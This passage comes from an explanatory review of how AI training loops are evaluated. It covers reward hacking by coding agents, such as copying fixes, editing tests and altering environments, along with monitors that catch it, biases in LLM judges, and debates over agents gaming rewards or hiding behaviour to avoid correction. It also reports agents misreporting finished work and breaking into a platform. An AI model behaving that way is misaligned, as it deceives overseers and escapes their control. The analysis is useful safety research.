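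Its programming tasks come from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed code changes. An automated pipeline separates each accepted change into a fix and a set of tests, then restores the code to its state before the fix. The agent reads a description of the problem, writes a patch, and receives the reward if the tests pass. The pipeline accepts a set of tests if the old code fails them and the official fix passes, so it has checked the evaluator on only two versions of the code.

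Tests chosen this way pass some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. One description read only "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for a bitwise operator, so a correct loop failed. Another task asked for a fix to an import error, but its tests checked unrelated physics calculations, so the fix didn't affect the result. A third set of tests required an output message with a spelling mistake in it. This kind of false rejection also makes cheating more attractive, because an agent working honestly from the description would almost never reproduce the mistake. In practice, the way to earn the reward is to find the tests or the original fix.

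To filter out bad tasks, the team built a quality judge, an LLM agent that explores the code, runs commands, and decides whether the task description is clear and whether the tests match it. The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 100. Given examples and the official fix, the judge scored 91 on clarity and 81 on whether the tests matched. Bad tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved, so some tasks that look too hard are actually broken. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and made little difference on a third, SWE-bench Verified.

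The quality filter does not stop agents from passing good tests by illegitimate means, so the team had an automated reviewer check the agent's attempts on the training tasks for seven suspicious behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| *All attempts* | | *60.0%* |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
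| Searching the code's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the test settings or environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only the behaviours that fetched a solution from elsewhere were associated with a higher pass rate. The team had already deleted later commits from the code's history and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. It takes the low pass rates further down the table as a sign that these measures worked. The rates are weaker evidence than the team suggests, because an agent that is stuck has more reason to tamper. Tampering could raise its chances and still be associated with a low pass rate because it happens on the hardest tasks, so difficulty may bias this comparison as the season did in the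 December website example.

The team then added a *behaviour monitor* to training. It logs an agent's commands, network access and edits, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduces the reward if any match. Periodically, another LLM agent inspects recent attempts for new tricks, and those that recur go on the list. The next table compares results for the model trained with the monitor and the one trained without it, averaged over the three benchmarks. The total pass rate is the sum of the two rows above it.

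| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| *All that passed the tests* | *68.79%* | *61.09%* |
| Triggered the monitor, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The study's introduction attributes the drop in hacked solutions and the rise in clean ones to both the quality judge and the monitor, but the experiment varies only the monitor. The total pass rate fell 7.7 percentage points, so anyone looking only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

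Code labelled "hacked" may still be correct. An official fix copied from GitHub usually is, but it doesn't show that the model could repair a bug nobody has fixed yet. "Clean" means only that the monitor found nothing. The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so it was not a held-out test. It counts an exploit missing from its list as clean, and a legitimate solution that happens to match a pattern as hacked. Leaving missed exploits aside, the true effect of monitoring lies between a gain of 20.3 points, if every flagged pass was a cheat, and a loss of 7.7, if every one was legitimate. The flagged behaviours make the lower end unlikely, but only a different detector or a hand-checked sample could narrow the range.

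Unit tests can't check whether a web page looks right or its menus open, so the team first tried a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots. Such judges ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. The ranking averages over 671 tasks, which cancels errors that remain in full when the reward is for a single page. When the team used these judges as a reward, models learned to write ever longer code, which raised the score. The replacement opens the page in a browser, carries out a planned list of clicks and keystrokes, and gives the judge a recording along with the code. With this reward, the code stayed about the same length and test scores were higher. An LLM still makes the final judgement, but that judgement now depends partly on what the page does, and in this case the extra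 grounding removed the bias towards longer code.

To grade whole software projects written from scratch, the team used an agent that inspects each project and writes its own tests. Early versions often graded by reading the code without running it. Some repaired the project's bugs before grading, or excused its failures. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects 67% of the time, as judged by the original test suites. A model trained on 9,139 examples selected by the agent scored 23.5 on the team's benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number chosen at random. But a model trained on all 19,050 available examples scored 24.8.

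*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the evaluator has to change as the model does. The monitor experiment fits that conclusion but doesn't test it, because it compares an updated monitor with no monitor. Training a third model under a monitor with a fixed list would show how much the updating matters.

### The case for rewards from the environment

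The Qwen team treats grounding as one means among several, whereas the reinforcement learning pioneers Silver and Sutton make it the foundation in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI agents will surpass human knowledge by learning mainly from their own experience, with rewards that also come from that experience. Language models usually learn from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues, because the expert will rate it poorly. They write that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance.

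Their alternative is to reward measured consequences. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design agent from tensile strength measured in a simulator. People can also provide these rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward for the recipe, but an expert who reads the recipe and predicts the taste does not.

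The ceiling argument identifies a real bias, but the ceiling is higher than it sounds. It is set by what the expert can recognise as good, and people can often recognise a solution that they could never have found. The main example of what lies beyond it is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, a proof checker is unusually unbiased, because a formal proof that passes is almost always valid. So is the score in the board games that Silver's earlier systems mastered, because the rules define winning. These successes show what an evaluator can do when it is both grounded and close to unbiased, whereas a resting heart rate is grounded but is not what the user means by health.

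Silver and Sutton recognise that a single signal such as heart rate will not make an agent do what its user wants. They propose a reward that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum,

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ,

where g₁ to gₖ are measurements and w₁ to wₖ are weights. In their sketch a neural network does the combining, taking in the agent's dealings with both the user and the environment. Asked to "improve my fitness", it might return some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps. Learning then runs on two levels. At the lower level the agent learns to maximise r. At the upper level the user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts r to raise that satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of automatic learning.

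The Qwen team also trained on user feedback, which tested part of this plan in practice. An LLM labelled software engineers' reactions in 535,737 exchanges with a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the reactions were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. The model solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified after ordinary fine-tuning on these conversations, and 59.8% after training that made approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. On an internal benchmark, the rate rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. So users' reactions carry useful information, although these users were all senior engineers at one company and could object only to faults they noticed.

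But the Qwen team chose not to turn the reactions into a learned reward function, because they thought a stronger agent would exploit the gap between that function and what users want. Silver and Sutton's neural network would be such a function, though users would keep correcting it.

### Does user feedback remove the bias?

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience but expects that paper's proposed rewards to produce dangerous agents. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts sleep, the agent can drug the user. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner, or first gather money and computing power in case they prove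 useful. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user.

Byrnes argues that the two-level scheme doesn't help because it only chooses among unsafe rewards. He imagines a hundred weights to adjust and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". Whether he is right depends on how many signals the agent can fake at once. If some dishonest plan beats every honest plan on all the signals, it wins whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. If an honest plan does better on even one signal, putting enough weight on that signal favours the honest plan. A paint shaker raises the step count but does nothing for the user's resting heart rate, so a reward with enough weight on heart rate would score real exercise higher. Byrnes's claim therefore holds for an agent that can take over all the sensors and the user, but not in general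 for a program in a sealed test environment, which may be able to fake one signal but not the others.

The best counterargument is that a biased reward can be corrected over time. Silver and Sutton point out that people constantly set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. A reward could be revised in the same way at the first signs of human concern, long before the damage became serious, though they concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The Qwen monitor is an example. When reviewers spot a new trick, they add it to the list, and the agent is no longer rewarded for it.

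That reply works for errors that people can notice in time to undo. A user would soon notice a tracker on a paint shaker but might never find out that the examiner took a bribe, in which case their satisfaction would confirm the wrong reward. The upper level is also an evaluator with its own biases, so the whole system can be no fairer than the feedback that guides it.

Byrnes accepts that developers can now fix bad behaviour by switching an agent off, changing the reward and training it again. He expects this to fail once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide what they are doing, and a mistake could then be irreversible. This is a forecast about more capable agents, and the Qwen results are not evidence for or against it. It matters little for a loop that only tunes kernels, but a great deal for the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind, which act in the world over months.

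Byrnes later added, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), that the problem will be severe in future systems because reward functions are written in code, not natural language. This point is weaker, because the Qwen web-page judge already applies criteria written in ordinary English. A reward therefore need not be limited to what a programmer can define exactly, but using a judge like this adds the judge's own biases to the reward.

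### Verifiers as crude utility functions

A more general argument applies to grounded and ungrounded evaluators alike. A complete statement of what people want would be a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome, including how the agent reached it and what else it affected. A verifier checks only one thing, such as whether the final answer is right, so it gives the same score to an answer the agent worked out and one it stole from another company's server. On this view, "reward hacking" is a misleading name, because the fault is in the function and the optimiser has correctly maximised it.

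Each patch to the function blocks one way of exploiting it, but a stronger optimiser tries more ways. Replacing the verifier with a learned reward model doesn't remove this imbalance. The agent can obtain as many scores as its computing power allows, while the reward model learns what people want from a limited number of human judgements. Training also treats the reward as certain, even for outcomes that nobody considered when designing the reward.

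A limited number of judgements cannot settle the value of every outcome an agent might bring about. Measuring outcomes more accurately doesn't help, because a measurement shows what happened, not whether anyone wanted it. This doesn't mean every training run will end in exploitation. Some goals, such as producing a formal proof, are narrow enough to state almost completely. For other goals, the evaluator can be imperfect as long as an exploit is harder to find than an honest solution, as some of the rare trigger phrases were in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

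The information missing from a score is often easy to obtain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Almost any person or language model would have called this unacceptable, but the score did not include that judgement. Impossible tasks make matters worse, because an agent with no way to report the problem can score only by cheating. Developers can correct both failures without a complete account of human values.

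## Can a judge that never sees the outcome serve as a reward?

An LLM judge could have supplied the judgement missing from the OpenAI agents' score. Many developers go much further and use a judge's verdict as the whole score, without measuring what the candidate does. Whether this works depends on how much of a candidate's true value shows in the text and whether the search can produce candidates that the judge overrates.

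### What the text can reveal

A judge can determine from a web page's source code whether the page has a form and how many words it contains. It can only estimate how many visitors will fill in the form, based on what it has learned about similar pages, and two pages that look equally good to it may perform very differently.

At best, such a judge gives each candidate the average true value of all candidates that look the same to it. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and let R² be the share of their variation that the judge can predict from the text. The best of n candidates by the judge's score then has an expected true value of

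√R² · m,

where m is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If R² is 0.49, the loop gets 70% of the gain that a perfect evaluator would give, about the same as with an unbiased measurement whose noise has variance 1. Asking the judge again doesn't recover the missing 30%, because the information isn't in the text. Strictly speaking this error is a bias, but a search can't exploit it. Candidates with high scores are, on average, as good as their scores.

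Real judges fall short of this ideal because they also reward features that add no value.

### Self-preference, position, length and style

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is a poor test of this, because that answer may be the best one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, with names hidden and the order shuffled. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

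All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average bias by 0.09 places, which suggests that they respond to a familiar style rather than to the name. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so these figures measure how far each judge departs from the other models, not from the truth.

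Familiarity also seems to explain much of judges' preference for answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models, with larger models judging the answers of smaller ones. Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. The family effect shrank by 61% after controlling for how predictable the wording was to each judge.

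The same experiment found a strong *position bias*. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge chose a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Random error can't explain a figure that high, because if a judge prefers answer A with probability p in either order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

Position bias differs widely between judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models and measured how far each model's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings, this bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a bias above 10 points, but they nearly always repeated their verdicts when asked again, so a developer who checked only for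 consistency would have rated them among the best.

The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points away from an even split in that study. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Order-dependent verdicts are also less accurate. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order made no difference, and on 47% to 51% of the others, which is roughly chance.

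Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, but longer answers may also contain more useful information. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from content by padding answers to nearly three times their original length. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the padded version by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the short one by 12 points.

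Formatting had a larger effect than length. When shown the same content as plain prose and with headings and lists, four of Soumik's five judges preferred the formatted version by margins of 40 to 76 points. Two people who compared a sample of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

These biases do different amounts of harm in an optimisation loop. Shuffling the order of the candidates turns position bias into noise. Length and formatting are properties of the candidates themselves, so a search can optimise for them, as Qwen's coding models did when they wrote ever longer code for a judge that scored code by reading it. Self-preference largely cancels if one model writes all the candidates, but it distorts comparisons with human work or other models' candidates. It may also steer the search towards wording that is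 predictable to the judge.

### Does less bias mean more noise?

A small survey suggests that a judge can't be both unbiased and reliable. *Mapping the Evaluation Frontier* (Liu, 2026) compared eleven pairings of an evaluator with an agent that learned which of eleven strategies to use. Liu measures bias by *coupling*, which is how far the evaluator's feedback shifts the agent's mix of strategies away from the mix it would adopt for the task alone. Liu measures unreliability by the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the coupling estimate from five runs, divided by its mean.

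The pairings with coupling below 0.2 had a coefficient of variation above 1, and those with coupling above 0.9 had one below 0.17. No pairing had both low coupling and a coefficient below 0.3. Agents also used less varied strategies under more strongly coupled evaluators, with a correlation of −0.989. But only five of the eleven pairings had complete data, and all eleven came from a single research group. The pairings with GPT-4o as the evaluator showed no coupling, which Liu attributes to a change in that model between May and June 2026.

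The definitions create much of the apparent trade-off. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so a mean close to zero can make it large even when the estimates are steady. When DeepSeek-V3 judged itself, the coupling was 0.033 and the coefficient 2.42, which implies a standard deviation of 0.08. For Qwen 3.7, the figures were 1.059 and 0.108, which imply a standard deviation of 0.11. DeepSeek-V3's estimates were therefore slightly steadier in absolute terms, even though its coefficient made it appear far less reliable.

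Coupling also differs from bias, in the sense of an error that favours some candidates, because even a perfect evaluator would shift an agent's strategies towards the ones that work. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that removing a judge's bias must add noise. If it did, more scoring would reduce the noise, and Liu recommends larger samples over accepting a biased evaluator.

### An agent, a sign-up page and three evaluators

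In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Hyundoo Park and Byungho Choi tested what a loop loses when its evaluator can't observe outcomes. An AI agent edited a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text to get more sign-ups. Simulated users then visited the site. Their chance of signing up depended on whether the page had a clear call to action, how large it was, how many steps sign-up took and how long the text was. The agent didn't know this formula and had no network route to the simulator. Park and Choi confirmed there was no route before each run by checking that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string stored on the simulator.

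In each cycle the agent proposed one change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, while rejected ones were undone. The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same, and only the evaluator varied:

- The first evaluator relied on the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement.
- The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
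- The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

Each condition had three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| | Agent's own claim | Stronger model | Simulated sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain or did harm | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Helpful changes rejected | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Best page reached (average sign-ups) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
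| Final page (average sign-ups) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle of all nine runs, so its claims carried no information and the first evaluator accepted everything. In one run with this evaluator, three real improvements raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer endorsements, an extra email field and a named testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91, but the loop recorded all six changes as improvements.

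The stronger model did only slightly better. Its rates correspond to accepting five of eight helpful changes and four of ten harmful ones. A judge that picked nine of those 18 changes at random would do at least as well about 32% of the time. The model's reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits because the banner looked clear and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

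To test whether the judge was simply weak, Park and Choi gave it a control task in which success was visible in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge's share of wrongly accepted changes fell from 44% to zero. The agent's own claims were still wrong half the time, because they were never checked against these requirements.

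The third evaluator also had the advantage of giving the agent feedback that included how many sign-ups each change had gained or lost. When Park and Choi removed the numbers and returned only "accepted" or "rejected", the final average was 110.0, close to the original 113.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the right changes rather than from giving the agent more information.

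The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study used only one agent model and three runs per condition. The third evaluator's runs ended anywhere from 92 to 130. Its error rate was zero by construction, because it used the same sign-up count that defined an error. For the same reason, its final page is always its best one. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after drafting their plan. The draft counted a change as an error only if it had exactly zero effect. Under that definition, all three evaluators would have made no errors, because every bad change that the first two accepted did harm.

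The simulated world also favours measurement because its users respond instantly and without noise. Real sign-ups fluctuate, so a rule that accepts any increase would let through some harmful changes by chance. The judge would also have looked better under a formula in which endorsements attract users. Park and Choi reply that plausible ideas often fail in reality too, and cite reports that about two-thirds of the ideas experts favour bring no improvement in online experiments.

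In one case that the experiment counted as a false rejection, the judge was arguably right. The agent removed the email verification step, which raised sign-ups by 7, and the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The sign-up count was grounded but biased towards changes that increase the number of accounts but lower their quality.

Park and Choi conclude that a better judge can't replace access to the world when success depends on something outside the text, but their experiment shows only that a judge without feedback fails at this task. Their control task, counting words, is easier than predicting what users will do, so the two tasks differ in more than where the evidence is. The judge also received its own past verdicts but never learned what had happened to sign-ups. If it had known, it might have worked out that extra text drives these users away. The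 experiment doesn't show how well a judge would do if it had learned from past outcomes.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, rewrote a small model's judging instructions until its verdicts matched the known outcomes of past customer-service attempts. On new attempts, the share of failures that the judge passed as successes fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This was a difference of only three attempts, and the judge's overall agreement with the outcomes didn't improve significantly.

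### When there is no outcome to wait for

The best argument for an ungrounded evaluator is that the outcome is often unavailable. There is no agreed way to measure some qualities, such as whether an explanation is illuminating. Some outcomes come too late, such as whether a training method will still help with models built three years from now. In other cases, checking the outcome does damage. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a live customer-service system, where the only way to find out whether an agent's refund goes through may be to issue it.

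Automated research has similar difficulties. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, nine of which ran the whole research cycle without a person. Only one of the nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates LLM agents.

A forecast is a judgement that someone can check later. Suppose an event has probability q, a forecaster gives it probability p, and the penalty is the squared difference between p and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The expected penalty is

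q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q. A penalty with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. A model trained to minimise this penalty learns from outcomes, so its training is grounded even though each forecast is not. The trained forecaster can score new candidates before their results are known.

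Training of this kind works for predicting world events. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 questions with known answers. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128, a smaller gap than for any of the larger commercial models compared. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) extends the method to biology, where the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis.

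A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative or biased. If half of all candidates succeed, a forecaster that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. A forecaster could also overrate tidy code and underrate unusual code by amounts that cancel on average. An optimisation loop may never reveal this bias, because it tests only the candidates with high forecasts. Checking for bias therefore requires testing some candidates with low forecasts too.

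### How well do models predict experiments?

A research loop would benefit greatly from good forecasts. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, points out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it and can use the computing power for experiments with less certain results.

In the natural sciences, early results were poor. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were much better at judging which of their answers to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered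 most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence. But they did better on questions the experts rated as predictable, so a laboratory could use human ratings to decide when to rely on a model's forecast.

Newer models do much better on machine learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight data-science competitions. They then ran the changes and asked five models to predict each new score from the code and a description of the idea. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best, with an R² of 0.49, and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38 and Kimi K3 0.13. Choosing ideas with Opus 5.5 would achieve about 70% of the possible gain without running anything, by the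 formula given earlier.

The 82% may overstate the models' ability. Half of the ideas came from prompts that asked for a worse score, and a change meant to worsen the score is probably easier to recognise than a promising idea that fails. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2, a slope of 0.61. An optimisation loop has to estimate the result from the prediction, and the slope in that direction is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. An idea predicted to gain one standard deviation therefore gains about 0.8 on average if the prediction comes from Opus 5.5, and about 0.6 if it comes from Kimi K3, so the predictions are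 too large for the ideas that a loop would select.

The models showed no self-preference. A model was only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about its own ideas than the other models were. This contrasts with the large bias in the clinical rankings, perhaps because predicting a number depends less on taste than ranking answers by quality does. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation.

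Predicting how a run will continue is harder. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did better overall than a rule that repeats the latest score. When a run had stopped improving, the models kept predicting gains, much as Park and Choi's agent kept claiming gains. Training on past results may help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that 8-billion-parameter models fine-tuned to compare research ideas ranked them better than frontier models without that training.

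### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Results can correct a forecast only if they arrive in time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), considers a case where they may not. AI agents would do the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable model is safe to deploy, and would finally produce an estimate of the probability that the model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can check that estimate by deploying the model and seeing whether it does something catastrophic.

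The research includes what Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test of honesty in an artificial setting reveals about behaviour in the real world. They assume that the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, but worry that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

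Training an agent on reviewers' verdicts can make its research look more improved than it is. Suppose 10% of the agent's reports contain an obvious error and another 10% a subtle one, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch half of all errors and reject 10% of reports. Training on their verdicts then eliminates the obvious errors but barely affects the subtle ones. The share of reports with errors halves, from 20% to 10%, but reviewers now catch only one error in ten, so the share they reject falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%.

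Combining the reports can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the experiments may share an assumption. Suppose ten experiments each have a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the experiments are independent, ten reassuring results multiply the odds that the model is safe by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Now suppose they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each experiment has a 90% chance of a reassuring result even when the model is unsafe. The same ten results then multiply the odds by only about 10. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden dependencies like this to be more common when AI agents do the research, because the agents share training data, weights and ways of reasoning.

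Human research has these problems too, and science has usually recovered through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable models can't count on this, because one overconfident assessment could lead to the deployment of a dangerous system. They cite evidence that current models often misreport their work. For instance, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. But people caught these errors, and the claim that undetected errors will be more common in AI research than in human research remains a prediction.

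They also consider training agents to forecast the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that the skill carries over to harder judgements. But such forecasts can only be as good as the experiments. An agent could perfectly predict the results of a flawed honesty test without learning about honesty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten known problems and similarly limits its conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

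Researchers can still test judgement on fuzzy tasks where someone knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects too recent to be in their training data, and comparing the agents' conclusions with what the original researchers found. They also suggest having non-experts supervise work that experts can grade, to see which methods of review help people catch errors they would otherwise miss.

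## When does a shaped reward lead the search away from the goal?

Some outcomes are measurable but occur too rarely to guide a search. Suppose a program works only if five independent settings are all correct, and each setting has ten options. If the evaluator rewards only a working program, a random search needs 100,000 attempts on average. A program with four correct settings scores zero, the same as a program with none, so near misses don't help guide the search. If the evaluator gives credit for each correct setting, the search can find them one at a time, in about 50 attempts.

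A *shaped reward* adds this kind of credit for intermediate steps to the reward for the final result. The idea comes from psychology. In the university lecture *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for entering the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. An animal trainer changes the reward as the dog improves, but in automated optimisation the intermediate credit often stays in place throughout, and a search may be able to collect it without finishing the task.

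### Paying for progress

Put an agent in a corridor, five steps from a goal worth 10 points, and end the episode when it arrives. To guide the agent, the designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. With a discount of γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns a discounted total of 14.5. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3.

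The best policy under this reward therefore never reaches the goal. Finishing would become the better choice only if the goal were worth at least about 49 points. More accurate measurement wouldn't help, because the agent actually takes every step that earns a point.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had this problem with a simulated bicycle. The agent gained reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost none when it turned back, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

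### Credit that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate credit that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem states that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. The proof is easiest to see by adding up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

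[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent's behaviour can't change. This result holds if potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Without discounting, every episode must also end in a state with a potential of zero.

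If the potential in the corridor is minus the number of steps to the goal, the first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 points, and the step back loses 0.95. The table gives the discounted totals for three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 1 point per forward step | With potential-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Goes to and fro forever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
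| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Potential-based credit adds exactly 5 points to each total, so walking to the goal keeps its full lead of 9.6.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore has to know enough about the environment to rule this out.

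The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen points out that the shaped problem becomes easy if Φ(s) equals the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, because the credit for each move then already reflects its long-term consequences. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based credit has the same effect on several learning algorithms as giving them the potential as their initial estimate of future reward. A poor potential may therefore slow learning, as a poor initial estimate would, but an agent that explores enough can correct it.

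### Selecting before the credit is repaid

The cancellation depends on summing rewards over a whole path. A loop that keeps or discards candidates by their intermediate scores compares them before later steps have cancelled the shaping rewards collected so far.

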